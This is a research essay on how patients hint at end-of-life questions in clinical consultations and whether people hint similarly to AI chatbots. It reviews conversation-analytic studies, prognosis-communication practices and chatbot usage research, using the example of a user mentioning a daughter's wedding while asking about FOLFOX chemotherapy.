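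In *Patient cues about end-of-life matters*, Land and Pino (2025) studied consultations, also at a large UK hospice, between patients and doctors, physiotherapists or occupational therapists. They looked for cues, meaning allusive or ambiguous remarks that might refer to death and dying, and examined what the professionals did next. HPCO, a Canadian hospice organisation, reports in its summary, *Patient Cues About End-of-Life Matters*, that they found 100 cues in 57 of 85 consultations.

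Land and Pino mainly distinguish between foregrounded and backgrounded cues. A patient foregrounds a cue by, for example, opening a topic with it or presenting it as news. The listener is then under some pressure to respond to what it implies about dying, and it is noticeable if they don't. If the patient makes a similar remark while doing something else, such as explaining how they manage the stairs, the cue is backgrounded, and the listener ordinarily carries on talking about the stairs.

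The summary's percentages give these counts, since there were exactly 100 cues.

| Type of cue | Professional engaged with the end-of-life meaning | Professional did not |
|---|---|---|
| Foregrounded | 36 | 15 |
| Backgrounded | 12 | 37 |

The professionals engaged with about seven in ten foregrounded cues and about one in four backgrounded ones. In one backgrounded case, a patient described keeping up a daily routine so as not to "surrender". The occupational therapist acknowledged this and went on with practical advice. In another, a doctor used a passing remark about ageing to begin a direct conversation about death.

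Whether a professional takes up a remark probably depends on more than where it is placed. One patient made a casual remark about preferring euthanasia, which Land and Pino counted as foregrounded, but the physiotherapist did not take it up. HPCO suggests that this was because of the physiotherapist's role. Talking about death is a larger part of a hospice doctor's job than of a physiotherapist's, so the professional's role may explain some of the pattern.

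The counts also record what professionals did, and the professionals may sometimes have been wrong. Land and Pino argue against earlier research's assumption that every cue shows a wish to talk about dying, and the distinction gives a listener a good reason to let some remarks pass. But a frightened patient may mention death only in passing because that is easiest. Land and Pino themselves suggest that moving gradually towards the subject may help with patients who are reluctant to talk about dying, even when the cue was backgrounded.

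The wedding example falls between the two types. The only question in the message is about FOLFOX, and people often give a date when they ask about a treatment, so the wedding on its own would be a backgrounded cue. If the user had written, "My daughter's wedding is the summer after next, so can I skip a week of treatment for it?", an assistant could answer about treatment breaks without seeming odd. But the sentence about nobody having said anything doesn't help the assistant explain a drug, and it stands alone as a report at the end of the message. An assistant that ignored it would be passing over something the user had made fairly prominent.

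Suppose the message had instead begun: "My daughter's wedding is the summer after next. Nobody has said anything about that sort of time." The cue would then open the conversation and clearly be foregrounded. The question about FOLFOX would also sound different, perhaps more like "Will this get me there?" than "What are these drugs?" A reply that covered only the drugs would ignore what the user chose to say first.

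Even then, the assistant could not tell from the order what the user wanted. The user asks about the drugs without waiting for a response, perhaps to turn to something easier. The change of order makes it harder to justify not responding to the mention of the wedding, but it doesn't make giving a survival figure much safer.

### Patients and relatives who ask directly

Some patients are less cautious. Van der Velden, van der Kleij and colleagues (2021), in *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care*, analysed recordings of 60 patients in the Netherlands who had asked to see a second oncologist. Forty-six of the consultations included direct discussion of prognosis, and 31 of these covered life expectancy (the others covered only whether the cancer was curable). Patients or their companions frequently started these discussions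 and often said explicitly that they wanted the information.

One oncologist began by asking a 57-year-old woman with breast cancer how to help her. The woman started to say "life expectancy", broke off, and asked how long she had left to live. Another patient waited to ask this until the oncologist asked for any remaining questions. When a third oncologist tried to find out what a patient had already heard about her prognosis, the patient replied, "Yes, but I actually want to hear it from you."

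Similar openings came before the cautious statements in the hospice, but the first two patients here responded with a direct question, so an invitation doesn't reliably produce a hint. People who arrange a second opinion have already made an effort to learn more, and some of these patients had apparently come for an estimate. Someone who takes a scan report to an assistant may be in a similar frame of mind. Still, the patients who asked explicitly did so with hesitation.

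Relatives can be direct too. In one of the Dutch consultations, a companion said that the oncologist was being very reserved about time and asked for some kind of indication. Anderson, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Managing uncertainty and references to time in prognostic conversations with family members*, studied 23 conversations between hospice clinicians and the relatives or friends of patients who were likely to die within hours or days. Families made the first request for a prognosis in most of the conversations, and they showed that they knew the answer would be uncertain. They had urgent practical reasons to ask, such as deciding whether to stay the night.

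The Dutch patients and companions also hinted by mentioning hopes for a good outcome or for taking part in some future event, as in the wedding remark. The oncologists mostly did not respond. One companion said they hoped to go on as they were for 40 to 50 years, but didn't know. The oncologist asked what the patient did apart from working.

Van der Velden and colleagues see missed opportunities here. They suggest that patients may hint because they are torn between wanting to know and not wanting to know, or because they are too polite to raise a painful subject. The oncologists may not have noticed the hints or felt able to give a good answer.

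Some of these remarks may not have been requests. The patients and companions didn't ask the oncologist to confirm their hopes or follow up by asking for specific information. A person who hopes for 40 more years may want somebody to share the hope, or at least to leave it alone. The woman in that case had already asked another doctor, and she told the consulting oncologist that the answer had been 20 years, 10 years and also 1 year. So if her companion's remark was a missed hint, it was not her only chance to discuss how long she had.

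The two settings also differed in what happened when patients repeated an earlier estimate. In the hospice, this helped the doctor prepare to give a new one. In the Dutch study, a woman said that she had asked her surgeon how long she had left and had heard anything from 1 to 20 years, depending on the medicine. She said she had therefore asked for an MRI scan, and the oncologist asked why she wanted it. Whether this kind of remark leads to a conversation about prognosis can depend on the listener.

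### When somebody else answers first

Patients often bring a partner, relative or friend, and these companions can affect whether a hint is followed up. Pino, Land and Hoey (2024), in *Moving Towards (and Away From) Possible Discussions About Dying*, collected 90 possible allusions to dying or to the progress of a disease. In nine of them, from seven consultations, the patient made the allusion and a companion was the next person to speak at any length. Each time, the conversation moved away from what the patient might have been alluding to.

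Only one companion openly contradicted the patient. Jason, who had a chronic lung disease, was talking to a physiotherapist who had compared his energy to a battery. Jason joked that there would be nothing left before long, then turned to his wife, Julie, and said he would be dead soon. "No you won't," said Julie. Jason said he knew, but then described wanting to give up completely a couple of months earlier. Julie later told him that he had to bother because she was there, and that he wasn't going anywhere. The physiotherapist agreed that this was his motivation and asked how he was sleeping.

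The other companions were less obviously opposed to the subject. Avery, who also had a lung disease, said it was hard to watch her husband, Ray, hang out the washing because she used to do it. "That's gone," she said. She breathed in as if to say more, but Ray added that she also saw how much the hoovering hurt his back. Avery agreed and said she would rather he left it. The doctor had to bring the conversation back by suggesting that the housework reminded Avery that she was less well than she used to be, to which she replied, "Exactly."

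Jan, a hospice inpatient with lung cancer that had spread to her brain, was preparing to go home. She told an occupational therapist that she had nursed her husband at home until four hours before he died, when she could no longer lift him, and how guilty she felt about breaking her promise. Her granddaughter Melanie told her that the therapists would arrange things so that she could be where she wanted for as long as possible. Melanie seems to have understood exactly what Jan feared, but her reassurance made it easy for everyone to move on to discussing equipment.

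Pino and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to describe most of this as avoidance. Julie was encouraging her husband, and Ray may have been defending Avery after earlier talk of her bad temper. They also warn against concluding that companions generally make these conversations harder, since companions sometimes raise the subject themselves. Pino and Parry found companions helping to prepare the way for an estimate.

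When a user is alone with an assistant, there is no Julie or Melanie to speak first, but the assistant could easily do what they did, for example by replying to the wedding message with encouragement about how many treatments are now available. A relative may also be typing for the patient, and then the assistant learns about the patient's fears only if the relative mentions them.

### How far these findings reach

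Researchers have recorded similar caution beyond these consultations. *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life* (Ekberg, Parry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of recorded talk and found some evidence that patients, families and clinicians refer to dying indirectly by default. In Lausanne, Bourquin and co-authors examined 134 consultations with people whose chemotherapy was not meant to cure them, and found that patients were usually the ones to bring up death.

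An indirect reference to death can be unambiguous, and it can be part of a direct question. "When he passes" avoids the word "dies", but its meaning is clear. Parry (2024) makes this point about several such phrases in *Communication in Palliative Care and About End of Life*, a review of 22 conversation-analytic studies. A patient who asks "How long before I pass?" is using a euphemism but asking directly. How often patients use euphemisms is therefore a poor measure of how often they hint.

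Nearly all the evidence comes from specialist care in rich countries. Ekberg and colleagues included only conversations in English-speaking countries. Parry's review also covered conversations in Dutch, Japanese and Swiss French, but every study came from a high-income country and all but one from hospitals or other specialist services. Most of the professionals were specialist doctors. Parry thinks people probably handle such sensitive conversations in similar ways elsewhere, which is reasonable but untested. The hospice studies are also not fully independent. Pino worked on the studies of life-expectancy requests, cues and companions, and the last two appear to use the same 85 recordings.

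Parry also describes the evidence on prognosis as patchy and found no studies of people resisting the subject. Anderson-Kittow and Bloch (2026) have since analysed one such case in *Family resistance to end-of-life prognosis in hospice care*. The family of a dying patient barely acknowledged what the doctor told them, questioned how certain it was, or replied about something else. One family can't show how common this is, but the case is a reminder that people can also signal indirectly that they don't want hard information.

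Hospices are also unusual because everyone there already knows that the patients have incurable conditions, and helping them prepare for the future is part of the staff's job. Pino and colleagues observe that some of the professionals seemed to follow a rule of treating any patient's remark that could be about dying as if it were. An assistant that followed this rule with everyone who asked about a drug would frighten many people who were thinking about something else.

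The rule works whether or not the patient meant anything by the remark, and Pino and colleagues say that what a patient intended is ultimately unknowable. But someone deciding what an assistant should tell a user needs at least a good guess at what the user meant, and these studies include no separate record of what each patient wanted to hear. The Dutch project did collect questionnaires from patients and oncologists, but van der Velden and colleagues used only the recordings to analyse prognosis. We don't know whether the companion who hoped for another 40 to 50 years was disappointed or relieved when the oncologist changed the subject.

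## How do experienced clinicians find out what a patient wants to know?

A doctor who hears a remark like the one about the wedding can give the patient a chance to say more and see whether they take it, without deciding at once what the patient meant. *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk* describes how three experienced palliative medicine doctors did this at an English hospice. In 14 of the 37 recorded consultations the researchers analysed, the patient and doctor talked about the patient's decline or death. The doctors' most common way to open the subject in those 14 was to ask for more about something the patient or a companion had already said. They did this 48 times in all, and never more than six times with one patient.

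### Open invitations

The doctors usually started with open questions that let a person say more without presuming what was on their mind. One man with cancer came with his brother, who told the doctor that the patient's breathing got worse when he was in pain and that he panicked. The doctor asked the patient what went through his mind at those times. "It's just cough," he said. The doctor asked what he thought was going to happen, then what he was thinking. The patient said he thought, "this is it now".

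The doctor had not mentioned death. Someone worried about his inhaler could have answered the same questions, so the patient could have kept talking about his cough without refusing anything. But the doctor did nudge the conversation by asking about thoughts instead of symptoms, and soon moved from the present to what might happen next.

The doctors also went back to things patients had said earlier. Lynn, who had severe heart failure, attributed a drop in her mood to fear, and spoke of "the reality of knowing what's happening". After the conversation had moved on, the doctor returned to what she had said and suggested that part of it was the fear of what might happen. Lynn replied that she had never been frightened of dying until just lately.

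A man with motor neurone disease had talked about throwing in the towel. When his doctor reminded him of this, he said he meant he would stop taking his pills. She asked whether that was all he meant, he said yes, and she accepted his answer. He may have been thinking about death and decided not to say so. Either way, her question left it to him to say what he had meant.

If patients passed up several of these openings, the doctors sometimes suggested what the patient might be thinking. The man with motor neurone disease said that another patient's death had "brought everything back home", and then struggled to go on. The doctor asked whether it had made him think about himself, and he said he had thought, "well you're going to die one day". The man with the cough had put his hopes in a clinical trial, so his doctor asked whether he ever wondered what would happen if no treatment worked.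 He said no at first, but eventually talked about the possibility of dying.

These later questions are harder to avoid. A patient can answer "What's worrying you?" by talking about back pain, but someone who doesn't want to discuss the future has to answer no to "Do you worry about what's coming?", which may be untrue.

The researchers found no evidence that the doctors took remarks like Lynn's as a sign that the patient wanted to talk about dying. The doctors may just have seen an opportunity to raise the subject. Besides trying to find out what patients wanted, they had a professional reason to bring up dying with patients who might never have mentioned it.

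### When an invitation becomes pressure

One patient, who had a tumour of the digestive tract, complained of back pain. His doctor asked whether he had any thoughts about it, and then what was worrying him most, but he kept talking about his back. Later she asked what he thought was happening with his tumour. He said he tried to shut his mind off it and did not want to know, and finally that he did not want to talk about it. The doctor accepted this and soon began to close the consultation.

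Open invitations are supposed to spare patients from having to refuse, but this man had to refuse anyway. He had arguably already declined by talking only about his back pain. But the man who said "It's just cough" had also talked only about his symptoms at first, and he described his fear of dying when the doctor asked again. The doctors could not have known beforehand which patient would say more if asked again and which would refuse.

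*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (2026), a research review, recommends giving people several opportunities to talk, because the right time varies and people change their minds. Offering one at each of several appointments puts less pressure on a patient than asking repeatedly in a single appointment. It may also be right to leave the subject alone. In workshops described in *Communicating prognostic uncertainties in advanced multimorbidity* (2025), participants discussed a patient reluctant to talk about the future. They first considered whether she needed the conversation at all, and most recognised that her reluctance might be helping her cope.

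### Asking for the patient's view first

Once the subject is open, the clinician needs to know what the patient already believes. The sociologist Douglas Maynard discusses a practice called the perspective-display series in *Delivering bad news in emergency care medicine* (2017). The clinician asks for the patient's view of the problem, then fits the news to what the patient has said.

Suppose a scan shows that a patient's tumour is growing. Before giving her the result, the doctor asks how she thinks things have been going. She says she has lost weight and doubts the drugs are working. The doctor can then agree with her instead of contradicting her, and explain what the scan shows. *‘BREAKS’ Protocol for Breaking Bad News*, a guide for physicians, notes that many patients already know their condition is serious, so a doctor who starts from what they know may only have to confirm the bad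 news.

If the patient had said that she felt stronger every week, the doctor would have learned how big a shock the result would be, and could have gone more slowly. Either way, the doctor learns what she expects, but not how much she wants to hear. A patient can be fairly sure that the treatment is failing and still not want to know how many months she has left.

*The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* (2022) presents the practice as a way to ease patients into accepting a prognosis, which assumes they will hear it. The question may also seem not fully candid, since the doctor already has the result and the patient may well guess this.

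### Warning, and waiting

Asking for the patient's view and giving a plain warning are both forms of what Maynard calls forecasting, which means signalling in advance that bad news is coming. *How to tell patients bad news* (Maynard, 1997) gives the example "I am sorry, but I have some bad news", after which the doctor waits for the patient to show that they are ready. A serious tone of voice or a closed office door can also be a warning. Patients often guess the rest, with something like "It is cancer, isn't it?", and the doctor only has to confirm it.

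Maynard contrasts forecasting, where the doctor warns that news is coming, with bluntness, where the doctor blurts it out, and stalling, where the doctor retreats into euphemism or false reassurance. In his account, a warning lets people work out the news before they hear it. People who get no warning, or are left in suspense, have to make sense of it on their own, and he argues that they are more likely to deny it, blame somebody or take it as a joke.

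Doctors who are trying to be kind can come close to stalling. *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations* (2026), a study of oncologists and patients with advanced cancer, found that some oncologists softened bad news with phrases like "tiny gland", or changed the subject straight after giving it. Some patients asked questions later in the consultation that suggested they had only just understood the news.

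Asking whether a patient is ready for bad news also warns them that the news is bad. If a doctor gravely asks whether a patient would like to know what the scan showed, the patient can infer that it was not clear, even if they decline to hear the details. A doctor could avoid this by asking every patient, before the scan, how much they like to know about their results. The problem is smaller in a hospice, because patients already know that their illness is incurable.

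Custom also affects what counts as a skilled approach. Maynard cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of American physicians said they would not tell a patient about a finding of cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% said they would. He also describes a Japanese tradition of telling the family but keeping from the patient anything that might make the patient lose heart. Recordings of experienced American doctors in 1961 would presumably have shown skill at not telling patients they had cancer.

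### Giving an estimate of time

Van der Velden and colleagues found that the Dutch oncologists in the second-opinion consultations tended to be vague at this point, stressing how uncertain the prognosis was and giving ambiguous estimates. The hospice clinicians in *Managing uncertainty and references to time in prognostic conversations with family members* were more definite. They answered the families of dying patients in categories such as "days", so the families knew roughly what to expect without anyone committing to a date.

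The clinicians and relatives rarely used words like "dying", because both understood that "days" meant days until death. When relatives acknowledged that nobody could be sure, it was easier for the clinicians to admit their uncertainty. The clinicians then supported their estimates with changes in the patient that they had already discussed with the family, so the family could follow the reasoning.

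Categories work well when death is close, but they are less useful to someone who may have a year. "Months" could mean missing the wedding or attending it, and a single figure would sound more exact than it is. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* (Chu, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how well clinicians predict survival. In the largest recent study it describes, of 2,036 patients in Japan, 35% of predictions were accurate to within about a third, 45% were too long and 20% were too short.

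One solution is to give a worst case, a most likely case and a best case. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022) tested a web tool that calculates these cases by multiplying the oncologist's estimate of median survival, the time by which half of similar patients will have died.

| Scenario | Patients it describes | Calculation | If the median is 12 months |
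|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The tenth who die soonest | Less than a quarter of the median | Under 3 months |
| Most likely | The middle half | From half the median to double | 6 to 24 months |
| Best case | The tenth who live longest | Three times the median or more | 36 months or more |

The scenarios don't cover every outcome. With a median of 12 months, someone who lives for four months or thirty falls outside all of them. By the tool's own percentages, this should happen to about 30% of patients. In the results, 7% of patients died within their worst case, 51% lived for a time within their most likely range, and 13% reached their best case, which leaves 29% outside all three.

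A range may also fail to answer the patient's question. If the median is 12 months and the wedding is 18 months away, the date falls within the most likely range of 6 to 24 months, yet more than half of similar patients will have died by then. A patient who hears that range could easily come away too hopeful. Chu and colleagues distinguish estimates of how long a patient will live from estimates of how likely the patient is to survive to a given time, and the second may be more useful to someone with a wedding in mind.

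Thirty-three oncologists used the tool with 222 patients, and 146 of those patients returned a questionnaire. Among those who answered each question, 91% agreed that having their life expectancy explained this way was helpful, 56% that it gave them hope, 41% that it upset them and 30% that it made them worried or anxious. Many must have found it both helpful and upsetting, so a patient's distress does not by itself show that the doctor was wrong to tell them. About one in five did not agree that hearing the worst case was helpful, which is a reason to ask patients before including it.

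All of these patients had said that they wanted figures, either unprompted or when their oncologist offered to discuss prognosis, so the results don't show what a doctor should do when a patient has only hinted. Nahm and colleagues also had no comparison group, and the patients who were most upset may have been less likely to return the questionnaire.

### What comes after the estimate

Clinicians also have to decide what to say once the patient or family has heard the estimate. *Transitioning out of prognostic talk in discussions with families of hospice patients* (Anderson, Stone and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 20 conversations from the same hospice research. In 11 of them, a relative or friend acknowledged the estimate, the clinician talked about how to keep the patient comfortable, and the relative or friend agreed.

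In one of these, a patient's friend asked, "you mean like days?" The doctor confirmed it and asked what she thought, and the friend herself described how the patient had deteriorated. The doctor then said the team would not try to prolong the patient's life but would make sure to treat any pain. The doctor had used words like "think" and "probably" about time, but said "definitely" about care. Anderson and colleagues see this turn from time to care as a move from something nobody could control to something the staff could.

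In eight conversations, the family raised a question or a worry before the clinician could discuss keeping the patient comfortable. One patient's wife accepted that the doctor could not be exact, while the daughter asked what was happening inside the patient's body. The doctor referred to "the body" and "the heart" in her explanation, then used the patient's name when she began to discuss comfort. In the one remaining conversation, the doctor moved to end the discussion straight after giving the prognosis.

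In most of these conversations, the family had acknowledged the estimate or asked their questions before the clinician turned to comfort, so the clinician doesn't seem to have been escaping an unpleasant subject. Whether comfort is an escape probably depends on its timing. *Does the delivery of diagnostic news affect the likelihood*, another conversation-analytic study, looked at how doctors announced test results. In 18 of 30 consultations, the doctor summed up the results in a word like "normal" or "fine", left the patient little time to respond, and then either reassured them further or changed the subject. None of those patients asked a question straight after the announcement. Those results were reassuring, but a hurried doctor could presumably shut off questions about bad results in the same way.

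### How this compares with what doctors are taught

Medical schools and hospitals teach similar steps in a fixed order. The best-known protocol is SPIKES. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotion, and strategy and summary, according to *Delivering Bad or Life-Altering News*, a guide for family physicians. At the invitation step, the doctor finds out how much the patient wants to be told. In ask-tell-ask, a shorter protocol, the doctor asks what the patient understands, tells them the news, and asks what they have taken from it.

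| What clinicians did in the recordings | Nearest step in SPIKES | Nearest step in ask-tell-ask |
|---|---|---|
| Invited the patient to say more about a remark | None | None |
| Asked for the patient's view of the illness | Perception | First "ask" |
| Checked that the patient was ready to hear more | Invitation | None |
| Gave an estimate and the reasons for it | Knowledge | "Tell" |
| Answered worries, then turned to comfort and care | Emotion, and strategy and summary | Second "ask", in part |

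The protocols are designed for a doctor who has arranged a meeting to give a patient news. The hospice doctors' open invitations come earlier, before anyone has decided whether to have that conversation at all. Someone who has just heard a hint is also at this earlier stage.

The protocols are also more direct. *Best Practices and Communication Strategies for Informing Oncology Patients About Treatment Discontinuation* (2025) suggests the question "What have you understood about your current condition?", which any doctor can memorise. The hospice doctors' questions are harder to teach because they grew out of what each patient had just said. The hospice doctors could also be direct, and openly proposed talking about the end of life nine times in the 14 consultations. An open proposal gets a clearer answer than an invitation to say more, but the patient also learns from it that the doctor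 thinks there is something to discuss.

### Does training help patients?

Recordings show what experienced doctors do, but experience doesn't guarantee that it is best for patients. The hospice study did not compare the doctors' questions with any other approach or collect patients' opinions of them. The consultations also averaged 48 minutes, far longer than most doctors get.

Randomised trials of communication training come closer to a test. *Is it possible to improve residents breaking bad news skills* assessed how junior doctors gave a cancer diagnosis to an actor playing a patient. Trained doctors asked more open questions and spent longer talking with the actor before giving the diagnosis. This shows that training can change how doctors behave, but a study with an actor can't show whether patients benefit.

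Trials of communication training have had mixed results with real patients. Fujimori, Shirai and colleagues (2014) assigned 30 Japanese oncologists to either a two-day workshop based on patients' stated preferences or no workshop. Patients who saw the trained oncologists were less depressed afterwards, though no more satisfied with their doctors' communication. Curtis, Back and colleagues (2013) assigned 472 American trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to either eight sessions of practice with simulated patients or their usual education. Seriously ill patients of the trained group did not rate their clinicians' communication any higher, and they reported slightly more symptoms of depression.

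The American result could mean that careful conversations about death do some harm, or that the patients understood their situation better and were sad about it, and the trial can't show which. The Japanese result isn't a reason to dismiss the American one, because the two programmes taught different things to people at different stages of their careers. Both trials tested a whole course of training, so neither shows whether any particular practice, such as an open invitation or a warning, helps.

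There is less research on what patients themselves want from these conversations. *The waiting room of uncertainty* (2025), a review of digital support for people awaiting possible bad news, found that most of the articles it screened were about training professionals and very few looked at patients' needs, preferences or experiences. It also points out that for a patient the bad news may begin with the first symptoms, long before a doctor tries to break it gently.

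## Do people hint to a chatbot as they do to a person?

The main objection to using findings about doctors and friends to interpret what people type to assistants is that a chatbot has no feelings to protect. If the user in the wedding example wants a survival estimate, nothing seems to stop them from typing "Will I live to see it?" So an assistant could explain FOLFOX and wait for the user to ask about survival.

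Social motives for hinting, such as sparing the listener an awkward refusal, should matter less with a chatbot than with a person, but the wish to control how much bad news one hears should matter just as much. There is some evidence that the social motives weaken, but almost none about the wish to control bad news.

### Are people blunter with machines?

In one study, people were more direct with a robot than with another person. Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, had German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either another person or a talking robot arm that researchers secretly controlled. Commands and similarly blunt forms, such as "Hold tight", made up 62.8% of requests and questions to the robot and 20.8% of those to a person. The least direct category, which includes hints,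 made up 1.5% of those to the robot and 16.7% of those to a person.

This supports the objection less strongly than it appears to, because 11 of the 12 least direct requests to people were suggestions like "I would say each of us does one side", which nobody could plausibly deny having made. The study had only 13 participants, and assembling a shelf is not a delicate subject. The robot also contributed little to the conversation, which may have encouraged people to give it orders.

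Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots*, compared how 40 people answered awkward questions from a robot or a person. Participants used more indirect politeness with the person when giving a disconfirming answer. This suggests that people take less care to spare a robot's feelings, though the study covered answers rather than requests.

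The evidence from typed chat is less clear. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a language model to rate messages that people sent to human service agents and to AI assistants. Messages to the human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how clearly people stated their requests. If people hinted to the agents and asked the assistants outright, the clarity scores should have differed. But people contacting a service desk probably have few delicate questions to hint at.

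Some people hint to an assistant too. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 typed conversations between people following a recipe and a cooking assistant that was really a person. Sixteen of the 30 users were terse and often just typed "next". Eight others were more polite and used what the researchers call statement hints, such as "I'm ready for the next step". These users could hardly have denied wanting the next step, so their hints show that polite habits carry over to an assistant, but not that people use hints with one to raise subjects they might want to drop.

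How people talk to an assistant also depends on how it replies. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which dermatologists posed as a chatbot. People sent them more messages and expressed more appreciation than people talking to language models did, presumably because of what the dermatologists wrote. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users adapt their language to a chatbot's at roughly the rate people adapt to each other's. An assistant that responds well to hints may therefore receive more of them.

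### Does fear of the answer remain?

Lance Stone, a rehabilitation doctor with kidney cancer, says in Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* that he can't constantly ask his oncologist to repeat his good prognosis, but that AI will listen "100 times a day". He doesn't have to worry about tiring a chatbot, and each answer was a comfort because his prognosis was good. Someone who expects a bad answer doesn't have to worry about tiring it either, but still has to read the answer.

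In *Health Inquiry with AI*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in mainland China to imagine having various health problems and discuss them with a chatbot. Participants asked more questions about embarrassing symptoms than about the other problems, although embarrassment can make patients hesitant with doctors. When they imagined a mental health problem, they expressed more worry and volunteered more about their sleep, work and relationships, which resembles troubles-telling. Sympathetic wording from the chatbot made their replies slightly longer but did not significantly change how often they asked questions or voiced concerns.

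The result for embarrassing symptoms supports the objection. But embarrassed people fear what a listener will think, whereas a person who dreads a prognosis fears the prognosis itself. The participants also only imagined having the symptoms, so they had no bad news of their own to fear. The study did not compare them with people talking to a doctor.

If social motives for hinting are weaker with a chatbot but fear is just as strong, a larger share of the people who hint to it will be afraid of the answer. To take invented numbers, suppose that 100 patients would hint to a doctor about how long they have to live, 60 to spare the doctor and 40 because they are afraid of the answer. If 50 of the 60 ask a chatbot outright, the chatbot receives 50 hints, 40 of them from frightened people. In that case, an assistant should be slower than a doctor to assume that a person who hints wants the figure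 and is only being polite.

### Brevity is not delicacy

Prompts to ChatGPT have become less explicit, which might suggest that users now hint more. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that left the requested action implicit rose from 37.1% to 52.0%.

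Here, a prompt is explicit if it names the action, as in "translate the text below". It is implicit if the user just pastes in code, or writes "here is the song" after an earlier message has made clear that they want a translation. Follow-up messages such as "Do the same for the rest" account for part of the rise in the implicit share, but the share also rose among first messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%.

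Šekrst and Karlić think users leave out more because they trust the system to work out what they want. Someone who types "to English" is saving effort and would be annoyed if the assistant didn't understand. But a person who hints about dying wants to be able to drop the subject, and may write more to keep that option. For example, the remarks about the wedding add two sentences to a message that would have been complete without them.

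Other changes in the prompts also suggest haste. Fragments rose from 12.5% to 21.7% of indirect requests, while questions like "Can you translate this?" fell from 24.8% to 12.4%. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" fell from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests, which would be unlikely if people were becoming more tactful.

The rise from 37.1% to 52.0% also excludes questions that seek information, because a question like "Who wrote this song?" has no separate action to name. Such questions stayed at about a third of all requests. Under the coding rules, a prompt that contains such a question counts as direct, whatever else it contains. The wedding message would therefore count as a direct question about FOLFOX, and the hint would not appear in the results.

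Publicly shared conversations are also unlikely to include someone's fears about dying. ChatGPT gained many new users between 2023 and 2025, so the figures can't show that anyone changed their habits. Still, users who have learned that an assistant will supply a missing instruction may also expect it to notice an unasked question.

### What people ask chatbots about illness and death

According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care, and seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. A user who is frightened at night may have no doctor to ask until morning.

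Most people who discuss their health with chatbots seem to ask for information directly. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real health conversations and used a language model to sort the users' messages into types. Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other type. Mental health conversations were an exception, since users often described what was troubling them. Only 1.99% of all conversations included disagreement or a negative emotion such as fear or frustration.

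These figures can't show that users rarely hint, because the researchers had no category for hints. They would probably have classed the remark about the wedding as background information. People who know that others will read their chats may also hold back, as Paruchuri and colleagues point out. And 55% of the conversations had only one turn, so the user never replied to show whether the answer was what they wanted.

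A direct question can also be a way of avoiding bad news. In about 23% of the messages that asked for treatment recommendations, users asked a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work for their condition. A user might ask about a prognosis in the same way. Someone who types "People live for years with this, don't they?" is asking a direct question but hardly requesting an unwelcome figure.

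Prognosis and death come up when researchers test chatbots with patients. *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care* classed 19 of 231 conversations (8.2%) as mainly about prognosis. *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology* describes four months of conversations with a chatbot for people affected by glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Fear of progression and concerns about the end of life were frequent subjects in the 15,197 messages from patients and caregivers. Neither analysis recorded whether people asked about these subjects directly or hinted at them.

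Other patients may save such questions for a doctor. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, every participant preferred to get medical advice about their cancer from a health professional, though they generally saw no need to consult one about something like a minor side effect. A patient with this attitude might ask an assistant what FOLFOX is but intend to ask only the oncologist how long they have to live.

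People may still want more than facts from a chatbot. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), 17 people with experience of depression tried a chatbot in set situations, including working out how to talk about depression with people they trusted. They valued emotional support as well as information.

### What typing changes

An assistant receives different evidence than a doctor would, even if a user hints to both in exactly the same way. The effects in this table are mostly inferred from what listeners do in spoken conversation.

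| Change in text chat | Possible effect on a hint |
|---|---|
| No pauses | A doctor can hear a patient start to say "life expectancy" and break off. An assistant sees only what the user sends. |
| No voice | The assistant can't hear a laugh or a tremor that would show how the user feels. |
| No gaze | The user can't look up to invite a response, or look away to discourage one. |
| Edited messages | The user can delete a direct question and send a vaguer one. |
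| Pasted documents | A scan report may contain hard information that the user has not read or understood. |
| Memory of earlier chats | The assistant may connect today's question with a fear the user mentioned weeks ago. |

Editing can make a hint easier to recognise as well as harder. Users can reread a message before sending it, so a remark they leave in is somewhat more likely to be deliberate than one made in speech. But many people type quickly and send messages without rereading them.

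A pasted document can mislead an assistant about what the user wants to know. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Using AI Chatbots To Get Reliable Information About Cancer* mentions a patient who was worried about his prostate cancer prognosis and entered his test results. Another patient might paste the same results just to learn what an abbreviation means.

Memory helps an assistant notice that a user keeps returning to a subject. It also makes it harder for the user to abandon a hint, because when the assistant brings up a fear from an old chat, the user sees that it kept a record.

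Conversation analysts have also begun to study what happens when talk with a chatbot goes wrong. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue that ChatGPT relies on people to repair the trouble. A user can easily explain a request for a translation that the assistant missed, but if it misses a hint about dying, the user has to say openly what they had chosen not to say, and some will give up instead. With voice assistants, people can have the opposite problem of dealing with replies they didn't invite.

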